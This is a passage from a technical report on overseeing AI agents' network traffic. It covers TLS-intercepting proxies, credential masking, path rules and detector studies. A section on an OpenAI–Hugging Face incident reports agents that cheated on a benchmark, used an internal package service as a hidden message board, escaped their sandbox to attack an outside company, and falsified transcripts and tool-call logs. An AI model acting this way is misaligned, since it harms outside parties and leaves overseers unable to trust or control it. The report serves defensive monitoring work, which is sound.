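| Inventory of installed software | No | In part | Yes | In part |
| Security vendor's search for known agents | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
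| Continuous log of programs and connections | In part | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Agent Detector | In part | In part | Yes | Yes |

The methods on the laptop do better mainly because they can connect traffic to a program and a user. A continuous log would also catch agents that start and stop between hourly scans, though the researchers didn't test one. None of these methods requires reading messages, so an employer who only wants to find unapproved agents has little reason to decrypt traffic.

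### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had far more access to its agents' records than most overseers do. It owned the machines, stored the transcripts and ran the internal service that the agents misused.

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of the security failures. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, and their investigation did not cover how well its safeguards worked.

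The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They worked in sandboxes without direct internet access but could install software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted internally. Agents used this approved service to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

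The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents also searched Hugging Face for information about how OpenAI would score them.

#### The warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Source of the signal | What followed |
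|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team's observations | Agents kept their access to the package service |
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program probes machines for open services | A security monitoring tool | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and staff found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover | An outage alert and the service's own records | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the agents' shared credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
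| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests from accounts tied to the package service | A security monitoring tool | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Agents regained internet access on 8 July, 11 days before the last of these alerts, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

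The failure to act on the June warning is the hardest to excuse. OpenAI says its responders had already worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test could continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the message board's significance.

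#### What the records contained

A destination log for the sandboxes would have shown mostly connections to Artifactory, the package service the agents needed for their work. The upload to codehost.example illustrates the same weakness of host-level records. Artifactory's own outgoing connections were more revealing. On 8 July an agent used it to reach an open-source project's public bug tracker, an odd destination for a service that fetches software packages. The next day OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The technical report mentions no alert from either event.

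The package service held clearer evidence, because agents that should only have been downloading packages from it were also writing to it. OpenAI later determined that they wrote the first file on 20 April. Most of the later messages were in cryptic but readable English. OpenAI ran the service, so its staff could read them there without decrypting any network traffic.

METR found in the transcripts that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting the activity, and the agent did neither in any of them.

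But overseers may have more transcripts than they can read. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators had to give most of the reading to other AI agents, which used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Those agents made mistakes, and one of them missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from a European think tank, argues that a warning sign that appears across millions of agent runs is too common to act on. It notes that the first useful leads came from monitoring OpenAI's infrastructure, not the agents' reasoning.

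OpenAI is more optimistic about automated reading. It says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for, and the report gives no false-alarm rate. The response in June also suggests that an earlier alert might not have stopped the tests.

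#### Whether encryption was the obstacle

The evidence points to unread records and weak responses as the problem. OpenAI never names encrypted traffic as an obstacle in its report, and every warning in the table reached staff without TLS interception. By the end of June, OpenAI knew about the message board and the misuse of the package service, the main facts that a decrypting proxy in front of the service could have revealed.

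A proxy that allowed only the requests needed to download packages could still have blocked many of the agents' messages without examining any HTTP bodies. OpenAI could also impose such a rule on the service itself. After the July outage, it restricted the types of requests that agents could make, but within days the agents found other ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Full content inspection would also have had limits, because in at least one case the data that agents sent out would have been unreadable even after TLS decryption.

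This is one case, in an organisation that ran both the agents and the service they abused. A company whose agents send data to somebody else's website can't inspect that website's storage or logs, so it would depend much more on its own transcripts, sensors and network records.

#### The monitoring OpenAI planned

OpenAI's plan puts most of the new monitoring on its machines and in its models' transcripts. It is adding sensors to its hosts, tripwires to catch intruders, and a common standard for monitoring accounts and networks. It also wants to monitor the reasoning and actions of every model that has access to tools.

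The plan sets deadlines for responding, which may matter more than the extra data. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts go to people on call around the clock. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the June alert should have led to a pause unless staff could show it was false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

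On the network, OpenAI is shortening the list of permitted destinations and adding checks for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes of traffic on approved connections. It doesn't say whether any of these checks will decrypt TLS. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks, partly to expand its monitoring.

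### When the agent can alter the records

Critics of endpoint capture object that an agent may control the machine that keeps the evidence. The agent might edit a log, stop a sensor or make a tool return a false result. The boundaries that AgentSight monitors are "tamper-proof", as Zheng and colleagues describe them, only while the agent lacks administrator rights. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's systems gained full control of a host machine and obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

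METR found that agents do try to falsify records. At least 20% of the agents in its dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They usually wanted to fool an automated grader that they expected to check how they had solved the task, but OpenAI wasn't using one.

Some agents edited or deleted log files on their own machines. This didn't affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those by a separate mechanism. Other agents falsified tool calls as they happened, so that the transcript showed a command that hadn't run or an output that the command hadn't produced. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible earlier in the transcript. METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler cases.

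OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different logs or different agents. Or OpenAI may mean only that nobody changed an entry after the system stored it. That would be compatible with METR's findings, since a secure log can store a result that was already false.

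Supporters of endpoint capture reply that the overseer should store the records outside the agent's reach. The agent's machine immediately sends each entry to a separate collector, using an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. If the agent later takes over the machine, it can stop or falsify new entries but can't erase the old ones. If entries suddenly stop, that is a warning sign. Canale and Soulis recommend an alert when a laptop sends no scan summary for more than a day, although an overseer of autonomous agents would want to know within minutes.

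Storing records separately protects them from later edits, but detecting entries that were false from the start requires a second record made elsewhere. METR used a second record to check how complete its data was. It picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript step that wrote each one. From the matches, it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts were still missing a small amount of activity, partly because container resets had wiped recent steps.

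An overseer could apply the same check to transcripts and a proxy's destination log, since some step in a transcript should account for each outgoing connection. If the proxy recorded 60 KB going to codehost.example while the transcript showed only a local test, someone should investigate, even though the proxy hadn't read the upload. The comparison needs accurate times in both records. The transcripts OpenAI gave METR had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and the investigators had to reconstruct the rest.

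## Decrypting traffic at a proxy

A destination log can show that an agent sent 60 KB to codehost.example when its transcript shows only a local test. To see what the data contained, or to block it, the overseer can have a proxy decrypt the connection. Decryption also makes several other controls possible, and the agent products that offer it mostly use it for those controls and do little with the message bodies.

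### The steps of interception

OpenAI added rules for decrypted requests to Codex's proxy in May 2026, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI MITM Hooks*, explains how they work. For the upload to jdoe42's repository, interception would go like this:

1. The proxy creates its own CA, which consists of a certificate and a private key. Codex keeps both in a folder on the user's machine. Anyone who gets the private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust this CA.
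2. The overseer adds the CA's certificate to the trust stores that the agent's programs use.
3. The agent's program sends a CONNECT request for codehost.example:443. Instead of opening a tunnel to the site, the proxy writes a certificate for codehost.example, signs it with its CA and completes the TLS handshake itself.
4. The program sends its request, and the proxy decrypts it. The method, the path with jdoe42's account name, the headers and the customer list are now all readable.
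5. The proxy applies its rules, and forwards the request, changes it or refuses it.
6. To forward the request, the proxy opens a second TLS connection to the real site and checks the site's certificate. The agent's program can't do this any more, because the only certificate it receives is the proxy's. If the proxy checks carelessly, as some interception products have, nobody will notice an impostor.
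7. The proxy encrypts the request with the second connection's keys and sends it. The reply returns by the same route. Codex's proxy applies no rules to replies.

### Rules about methods and paths

Without decryption, a proxy can block codehost.example but can't tell a download from an upload, because the request's method is inside the encrypted tunnel. Codex has a "limited" mode that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, three methods that normally change nothing. According to *codex-network-proxy*, OpenAI's description of the proxy's code, this mode refuses every HTTPS tunnel unless decryption is on. Otherwise, it would let through requests whose method it couldn't check. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the same restriction on methods as an option for the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers.

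Read-only access of this kind is awkward for coding agents because git sends a POST request even when it downloads a repository over HTTPS, so limited mode would block an ordinary download. Limited mode also restricts what an agent can change more reliably than what it can leak.

Anyone who relies on limited mode should test it first. An earlier copy of *codex-network-proxy*, included in another developer's software package, contradicts itself. According to one passage, limited mode blocks HTTPS tunnels, but according to another, it leaves them open and unchecked. The later text omits the second passage. OpenAI's *Permissions*, the user settings reference, covers rules about hosts but has no entry for limited mode or decryption, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't yet consider either feature finished.

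Path rules are more useful for an agent that has to upload. In Codex, a rule for decrypted requests is called a hook. A hook for the company's own repositories could contain these lines:

```
host = "codehost.example"
methods = ["GET", "POST", "PUT"]
path_prefixes = ["/repos/ourcompany/"]
```

The proxy would forward an upload to the company's repositories and refuse the one to `/repos/jdoe42/`. Once a host has any hooks, Codex refuses every request to that host that doesn't match one, so an overseer who writes a hook only for uploads will also block downloads. Hooks can also match headers and the query (the part of an address after the question mark), but not message bodies. OpenAI has reserved a setting for matching bodies, but Codex rejects any configuration that uses it.

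OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, lets the overseer choose which traffic to decrypt. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the proxy decrypts traffic to destinations the overseer has marked as web services and checks the method and path of each request. It relays traffic to unmarked destinations without reading it. Each rule also names the programs that may use a destination, so an overseer can let git reach codehost.example but block a script from doing so. A proxy on a separate machine couldn't enforce such a rule because it receives only the connection, not the identity of the program that opened it.

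An example in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* shows how specific the rules can be. It gives an agent read and write access to GitHub's programming interface, but forbids it from submitting reviews of proposed changes, altering the protection on important branches, or changing the rules that govern a repository. The agent can still propose code, but it can't approve the code or remove the checks on it. A destination rule couldn't separate these actions, since they all use the same host. OpenShell also has an audit mode, which logs violations but lets the requests through, a sensible way to test new rules before they can break anything.

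For some services, a request's method and path show little about what it does. With GraphQL, a query language that many web services use, clients usually send every request to a single address and put the details in the body. OpenShell therefore reads the body of a GraphQL request, up to 64 KB by default, to determine whether it fetches or changes data and which top-level items it names. A rule can then let an agent create an issue but not delete a repository.

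NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026), a marketing page, recommends allowing GET requests to an interface and blocking POST and PUT. This suits an agent that only needs to look things up. For a coding agent, the path rule is the better defence, and it would have stopped the upload to jdoe42. But if the agent committed the customer list to one of its company's public repositories under a harmless file name, the host, method and account would all be correct, and the leak would be visible only in the request body.

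### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Agents need passwords and access tokens, and an attacker who takes over an agent through prompt injection may try to steal them. With credential substitution, the agent holds only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential in outgoing requests.

In Claude Code, this is the purpose of the experimental decryption setting, which, as the first section noted, adds no content filtering. Suppose a user wants to protect a GitHub token:

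1. The user marks the token as masked and lists api.github.com as the host that may receive it.
2. Commands in the sandbox find a placeholder where the token would normally be. Claude Code makes up a new one for each session.
3. A command puts the placeholder in its request, just as it would the real token.
4. The proxy decrypts the request. If the host is on both the allowlist and the token's own list, it replaces the placeholder with the token.
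5. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub.

An attacker who obtains the placeholder can't use it anywhere else. Mistakes are mostly harmless too. If decryption is off, for instance, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and the login fails. But some defaults need care. Anthropic notes that if the user lists no hosts for a token, the proxy inserts the token in requests to every host on the allowlist. When Claude Code tries to mask part of a file and can't find the secret in it, it leaves the real file readable by default. Claude Code ignores masking instructions from a repository's own settings files, because they would let the repository's author decide where the user's credentials go.

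Docker's *Credentials* describes two ways that Docker's sandboxes add credentials to requests. For common services, the proxy overwrites the header that identifies the sender, whatever the agent put there. For other services, an experimental command replaces a placeholder wherever it appears in the request, including the body.

The first method can also block uploads made with someone else's credentials. If the upload to jdoe42's repository carried a token for jdoe42's account, the proxy would replace it with the company's token. The site would then refuse the request, because the company presumably has no right to write to that repository. Placeholder substitution wouldn't block the upload, because it changes only requests that contain the placeholder. Codex's hooks can also replace the sender's header.

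None of these methods stops an agent from misusing a credential while it runs. For example, an agent that can push code with the company's token can also push bad code. But the methods do prevent anyone from copying the token and using it later from somewhere else.

#### Why the proxy must sign some requests again

Requests to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, don't contain the secret at all. The client uses the secret to sign each request in a format called Signature Version 4:

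$$\text{signature} = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, m).$$

HMAC produces a short code that nobody can compute without the key $k$. The client derives $k$ from its secret, the date, the region and the service name. The message $m$ includes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the method, path, selected headers and usually the body. AWS also knows the secret, so it repeats the calculation and compares the results.

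If an agent signs a request with a placeholder secret, AWS will reject the signature. The proxy has to discard it and compute a new one with the real secret, because swapping one string for another in the request isn't enough. Claude Code's proxy recognises these requests by a second placeholder, which stands in for the access key ID, the public label AWS uses to find the right secret. If the user masks only the secret, the proxy can't recognise the request, and AWS rejects it.

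The proxy may need the whole request body before it can compute the hash. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* gives a limit of 10 MiB for such bodies in OpenShell. For larger uploads, the proxy can sign only the headers and mark the body as unsigned, if the service accepts that. Some clients sign a long upload piece by piece as they send it, and OpenShell can't reproduce those signatures. Claude Code's proxy also can't reproduce the signatures for streaming uploads, links that carry their own signature, or requests that use SigV4A, a variant of the format. By default, it blocks any of these requests that uses a placeholder.

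Protecting a credential doesn't always require decryption. When an agent in a Docker sandbox connects by SSH, another encrypted protocol, it can ask a program on the user's machine to sign on its behalf. The private key stays on that machine, and nobody intercepts the traffic. Web services that expect a token in a header offer no equivalent, which is probably why sandbox providers have adopted decryption. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced both features together in April.

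### What each purpose requires

Companies often discuss decryption as if it always meant reading people's messages. The four main purposes need quite different amounts of content:

| Purpose | What the proxy uses | What the overseer has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing methods and paths | Method, path and sometimes headers; the body for GraphQL | Nothing beyond the decision |
| Protecting credentials | The header or placeholder; the whole body for some signatures | Nothing |
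| Logging requests | Host, method and perhaps path | One entry for each request |
| Scanning bodies | The whole message | The findings, often with the text that caused them |

Only scanning requires a person or detector to examine what a message is about. The other purposes sometimes require the proxy to process a message body, but it can discard the text immediately. An overseer could therefore decrypt traffic to enforce path rules while promising employees that nobody will read or store their messages, although employees would have to trust the overseer to keep that promise. The security risks of interception remain, because the proxy holds the whole decrypted message even if the rules use only part of it, and every program has to trust the proxy's CA.

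Logging falls in between, since paths and queries can contain names and search terms. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* lists auditing the addresses an agent contacts as one use of decryption in Codex. But according to OpenAI's description of the proxy, the audit events deliberately leave out the full address, path and query. They record the host, port, method, decision and time to the millisecond, and can include a conversation identifier. These details are enough to match a request to a step in the transcript, which OpenAI's records made difficult for METR. They wouldn't show that an upload had gone to jdoe42, even though the proxy had read the path to apply its rules.

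### Programs that refuse the proxy's certificate

Because programs use different trust stores, the overseer may have to install the proxy's CA in several places. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes how the company's Hermes agent copies the CA's certificate into the sandbox and then sets several environment variables, because a Python library, the download tool curl and the Node.js runtime each have their own. Vaughan warns that programs built on Java or on Electron, a framework for desktop apps, need separate configuration.

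Reflection faced this problem when training its Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a stage of training with more than 100 million rollouts (attempts at tasks) in about four weeks. Tasks that involved tools ran in sandboxes spread over more than 20 computing clusters. The agents needed network access to install software, but the team worried that the agents might harm outside systems, flood them with requests, or find ways to cheat on their tasks.

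The team installed its CA in the trust stores of the operating system and particular programming languages, and configured common package managers to use it. Programs with their own trust stores needed further work, and those with strict certificate pinning remained incompatible. The report doesn't give the number of programs in either group. Reflection supplied the base images for its sandboxes, which made the job easier than it would be on employees' laptops.

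Traffic that the rules allow goes to a shared service that routes requests, caches replies and logs each request under the sandbox that made it. Caching alone is a reason to decrypt, because a cache can't reuse a reply it holds only in encrypted form. The team doesn't list content scanning among the service's functions.

#### Certificate pinning

A program that pins a site's certificate or public key refuses all others, even if a trusted CA has signed them. Pinning protects against a CA that issues a certificate to the wrong person, whether by mistake or under pressure. The proxy's certificate has a different public key from the real site's, so the program rejects it as it would an impostor's.

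Chrome and Firefox have built-in pins to catch public CAs that misbehave. By default, the browsers ignore these pins when a certificate leads back to a CA that the user or an administrator added to the machine. Someone who can add a CA could also alter the browser, so enforcing the pins would give little protection against them, and it would break interception that companies had set up on purpose.

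Other programs may enforce their pins without exception. Some developers want to stop even the machine's owner from reading the traffic, and others may never have thought about company proxies. An overseer can usually add a CA to a program's own trust store, but there is nowhere to add one for a strict pin.

Decrypting traffic at a proxy can also break connections that use mutual TLS, in which the server asks the client for a certificate and the client proves its identity by signing the handshake with its own private key. A proxy without that key can't complete the handshake in the client's place. NVIDIA gives this as a reason to switch off OpenShell's decryption for a destination.

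If a program won't work with the proxy, the overseer can replace the program, block it or let its traffic through unread. Exempting a site that only serves software updates gives up little oversight, but an exemption for codehost.example would remove the method and path rules where the company needs them. Workarounds can also weaken network isolation. For example, tools such as gh can have certificate failures on macOS, and Anthropic suggests that users with their own decrypting proxy address these by turning on a setting named enableWeakerNetworkIsolation.

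### Checking content without full decryption

Cryptographers have tried to let a proxy enforce rules about a message without reading it. The two main approaches are searchable encryption, which lets the proxy look for keywords in encrypted text, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let the client prove that its message follows the rules.

#### BlindBox and searchable encryption

BlindBox, a research system from 2015, was the first to search encrypted traffic for the patterns in a proxy's rules. As *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019) explains, the sender transmits everything twice, once over ordinary TLS and once in a form that the proxy can search. For the second copy, the sender cuts the text into short pieces. In slightly simplified form, it sends each piece $t$ as

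$$\bigl(s,\ \mathrm{AES}_{\mathrm{AES}_k(t)}(s)\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{AES}_x(y)$ means $y$ encrypted with the key $x$, $k$ is a key that only the two ends know, and $s$ is a number that changes so that repeated words look different. For each keyword $r$ in its rules, the proxy has $\mathrm{AES}_k(r)$ but not $k$. It uses this value to encrypt $s$ and compares the result with what the sender transmitted. If they match, the piece is almost certainly the keyword. BlindBox can also let the proxy decrypt the rest once it has found a match, much as police need probable cause for a search.

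Preparing the rules adds the most overhead, because the proxy needs a new value for every keyword in every session and has to get these values without learning the key. The second copy of the data also takes a lot of bandwidth. *Towards Practical Encrypted Network Traffic Pattern Matching for Secure Middleboxes* (2020) reports that designs of this type can use 77 to 120 times the bandwidth of the original traffic, which would increase the 60 KB upload to between 4.6 and 7.2 MB. The paper's own design avoids most of the extra bandwidth and keeps the delay to microseconds, but it needs a lot of memory.

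Most overseers also want more than keyword matching. BlindBox can't search encrypted text for general patterns such as "any sixteen-digit number" (*A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Encrypted Traffic Inspection over Network Middleboxes*, 2021). To catch leaked customer lists, a company would have to use the customers' names as keywords.

BlindBox needs software at both ends of the connection, and codehost.example has no reason to install it. The worst problem for agents is that the proxy can't tell by itself whether the searchable copy matches the real message, so it has to trust that at least one end is honest. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) notes that this assumption fails when an attacker controls both the malicious software and the server. It would also fail if an agent under an attacker's control sent data to the attacker's server.

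#### Zero-knowledge middleboxes

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* applies this idea to enforcing network rules (a middlebox is a device, such as a proxy, that sits between the two ends of a connection). The client encrypts its message with ordinary TLS 1.3. It then proves to the proxy that its encryption key is the one from the handshake the proxy observed, and that the message, when decrypted with that key, obeys the rules. The proxy forwards the message only if the proof is valid. The server needs no changes and can't tell that the check took place.

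*Zero Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, 2022) mainly tests a filter for DNS lookups, which are very short messages. The proxy needed only 2 to 5 milliseconds to check a proof, but the client needed several seconds to produce one and might have to store hundreds of megabytes of data. Producing a proof took 6.8 seconds for a 500-byte encrypted lookup and 3.1 seconds for a 255-byte one in a different format. Each session also began with a proof about the key, which took 16.5 seconds after optimisation, down from 94. A different proof system cut this to 1.7 seconds, but the proof grew from 128 bytes to about 49 KB and took the proxy 227 milliseconds to check.

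Proofs take longer for longer messages. If the time rose in proportion to length, a proof about the 60 KB upload would take nearly 14 minutes. That is a rough guess from a single data point, and later systems are faster. APNIC's *Unpacking zero-knowledge middleboxes* (2022) called the technique "not yet fully practical". *Zombie* (Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, 2024) described the earlier performance as impractically poor and presented a system that does most of the proving during idle time between requests. The paper described this system as on "the verge of practicality".

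An overseer who runs the agent's machine could check messages there before encryption, without this kind of cryptography. But an attacker who took over the machine could make a local checker approve anything, whereas they couldn't produce a valid proof for a message that broke the rules. For now, Codex, Claude Code, OpenShell and Docker's sandboxes use ordinary decryption for the controls described here.

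## What detectors find in decrypted agent traffic

Path rules work when an overseer can say in advance which requests are wrong. For other kinds of misconduct, a detector has to read the decrypted traffic and pick out the harmful requests. Three studies from 2026 tested different detectors. One used a standard collection of malware rules, which found nothing. Another used a small language model trained on agents' traffic, which caught almost every attack. The third used a general-purpose language model that compares each request with the agent's task, and it stopped about nine attacks in ten. But the studies tested such different things that these results don't show how much decryption contributed.

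### Malware rules on tool calls

Suricata is a free program that checks network traffic against a list of rules and raises an alert when one matches. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Muhammad Abdullah Sohail of the University of Calgary tested how it responds to MCP traffic. Sohail wrote a program that generated eleven patterns of traffic. Seven imitated agents calling remote tools, some with pauses for the model's reasoning and some at machine speed. Two imitated malware contacting its controller, one imitated a person browsing, and one imitated a routine status check.

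Each pattern ran for 60 seconds, five times each over ordinary TLS, through a decrypting proxy, and without encryption. Suricata had 44,236 active rules from the free Emerging Threats Open collection. It raised no alerts on the MCP traffic over TLS or after decryption, although the decrypted messages exposed the names of MCP methods and the arguments of tool calls. Without encryption, two of the MCP patterns occasionally triggered alerts, which Sohail traced to a header missing from the generated requests.

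Suricata correctly raised no alerts on the generated messages, which contained no attack. It also raised none on the simulated malware, which copied only the timing of real malware. The experiment therefore can't show how many attacks Suricata would miss.

The rules will probably still miss real misuse. *RuleAutoPilot* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) explains that most Suricata rules look for particular bytes, such as the domain name of a server that controls malware. A minority count events, such as a rule that alerts when a machine opens at least 70 connections to a certain port within a minute. Both kinds depend on a feature that marks traffic as malicious wherever it appears.

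A hijacked agent's tool call may have no such feature. A call that reads customers.csv can consist of the same bytes whether the user or a hidden command on a web page prompted it. The upload to jdoe42's repository is a valid request to a reputable site, and only someone who knows that the account isn't the company's could tell that something is wrong. A cruder rule, such as an alert on every tool call containing "exec", would also flag a harmless tool named execute_query.

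Sohail proposes rules that parse the structure of MCP messages and flag unusual arguments. Another proposal would add a label to the TLS handshake to identify agent traffic, so that a company could apply a policy to it without decrypting it. The label could help an overseer find agents, but a hijacked agent would send the same label as any other.

#### Timing scores of zero

The study also used RITA, a program that looks for malware contacting its controller at regular intervals. RITA scores each pair of machines from 0 to 1, and security teams treat 0.8 or more as a reason to act. All eleven patterns, including the highly regular simulated malware, scored 0.0 in every condition.

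The simulated malware scored 0.0 because each run produced fewer than 12 connection records, too few for RITA's statistics. RITA then reports 0.0 instead of "unknown". Sohail considers the scores for MCP traffic a real gap, arguing that a language model's irregular pauses don't resemble malware's steady rhythm. That may be right for some of the patterns, but one MCP pattern sent requests at a steady pace and also scored 0.0. The MCP runs were just as short, and the paper doesn't give their connection counts, so they may also have had too few connections for RITA to analyze. A better test would run for hours and include a recording of real malware to confirm that RITA was working.

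#### What readable text adds for ordinary malware

Decryption has a clearer use against conventional malware. Ur Rehman and colleagues found that 64% of the 13,645 rules Emerging Threats Open published over two years inspect unencrypted content. They also built a system in which a language model writes Suricata rules from recordings of malware traffic, and scored how closely its rules' alerts matched those from expert-written rules. The F-1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.614 for mostly unencrypted recordings and 0.355 for mostly encrypted ones.

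Encryption may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups contained different malware and only 76 of the 1,296 recordings were mostly encrypted. For 40 fully encrypted samples where the expert rule matched content, the system wrote 89 rules. Of these, 64 relied on a hostname from the handshake or a DNS lookup, which an overseer with a destination log already has.

### A detector trained on agents' traffic

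*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to find MCP tools that work as advertised but secretly do something else too. In one example, a tool correctly reports the time in Kolkata while sending dozens of queries to a device on the internal network. The agent's transcript would contain only a question about the time and the right answer.

The researchers built their benchmark from 109 real MCP servers with 984 tools. A coding agent inserted attack scripts into the tools' code, using 29 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Another agent used each tool for an ordinary request while the researchers recorded the network traffic. The benchmark has 19,961 combinations of server, tool and technique, including the unmodified versions.

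ShieldNet turns each recording into a list of events in order of time, such as DNS lookups and connections. A local proxy decrypts web requests and replies, and ShieldNet adds them to the list. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, then labels the list as benign or names an attack technique. The researchers trained it on about 6,000 recordings and compared it with several other methods:

| Method | What it examines | F-1 score | Benign tools wrongly flagged |
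|---|---|---|---|
| Three MCP scanners | The tool, without running it | 0.03 to 0.17 | 1% to 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | The tool's inputs and outputs | 0.05 | 2.2% |
| Suricata | Network traffic | 0.06 | 0% |
| Safe-NID, a trained intrusion detector | Network traffic | 0.974 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | The list of events | 0.908 | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | The list of events | 0.884 | 94.2% |
| ShieldNet | The list of events | 0.998 | 2.2% |

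On individual recordings, ShieldNet scored 0.995 with 0.8% false alarms, and it made the agent's work take 21% longer. It also did well on three attack techniques left out of its training data, with F-1 scores between 0.949 and 0.982.

Safe-NID's line in the table shows why the F-1 scores are misleading. It flagged every tool and still scored 0.974, because nearly all the test cases were malicious. If a share $m$ of the cases is malicious, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of $m$, so

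$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{1+m}.$$

A score of 0.974 means $m$ is about 0.95. Harmful tools would be rare in most companies, so even a false-alarm rate of 2.2% could produce many more false alarms than real ones. The last column is therefore more informative than the F-1 scores.

Suricata's result partly fills the gap in Sohail's experiment, since these recordings contained attacks. With no false alarms, an F-1 score of 0.06 means Suricata caught only about 3% of the malicious tools. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether Suricata received the decrypted requests.

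#### Removing the decrypted content

Yuan and colleagues also tested ShieldNet without the decrypted requests and replies. The share of benign tools it wrongly flagged rose from 2.2% to 89.6%, which they explain by saying that it often misclassified ordinary encrypted traffic as exfiltration. Its F-1 score fell only to 0.977, but flagging every tool would have scored almost as high. If they are right, the detector could catch attacks without decryption, which mainly helped by reducing false alarms.

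This is the most direct evidence for decryption in the three studies, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers don't say whether they retrained the detector for this test. A model trained on lists that include decrypted requests might do badly on lists without them, even if the remaining traffic held enough information. False alarms fell to 38.6% when the researchers also replaced the list of events with raw packet data, which supports this explanation because the detector then had less usable information.

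The decrypted traffic also included the agent's calls to its model, which contained the user's request and the tool's answer. An overseer who keeps transcripts already has that text. The study didn't test whether a transcript combined with undecrypted traffic would work as well, which is the comparison such an overseer most needs.

The benchmark may also have made detection too easy. Each attack script sent an extra signal, such as a ping, so that the researchers could confirm it had run. Pings appear in the published example of ShieldNet's input, and the paper doesn't mention removing them. The detector could have learned to treat pings as a sign of an attack, which wouldn't help against a real attacker. Pings are visible without decryption, so this flaw would inflate the overall accuracy more than it would inflate the apparent benefit of decrypting.

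Many of the attacks didn't use HTTPS. The Kolkata tool's queries used a network-management protocol that ShieldNet could read without the proxy. A sandbox that let the tool reach only approved hosts would have blocked those queries.

### Judging each request against the task

AgentBouncer, a defence for coding agents, tries to stop harmful actions before they happen. It intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) argues that system calls reveal too little about network traffic. The kernel receives only a numeric address and a port. Installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker therefore look alike, because both connect to some address on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS.

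AgentBouncer therefore sends all outside traffic through a decrypting proxy, which passes the method, full web address and body of each request to a language model called the arbiter. The arbiter also receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for making that call. It assesses whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. It refuses anything unsafe, and the less necessary a request seems, the higher the arbiter's confidence in its safety must be. The program that made a refused request gets a permission error, while the agent gets an explanation and can continue working.

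Asking a language model about every system call would be far too slow. A list of 60 standing permissions and a store of earlier decisions cover almost all calls, so the language model arbiter makes only about eight of the roughly 28,000 decisions in an average task.

This design is suited to judging the upload to jdoe42's repository. The arbiter would have the task, the path and the file, while Suricata's rules have no information about the task. Fixing a bug doesn't involve sending a customer list to a stranger's account.

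#### Results

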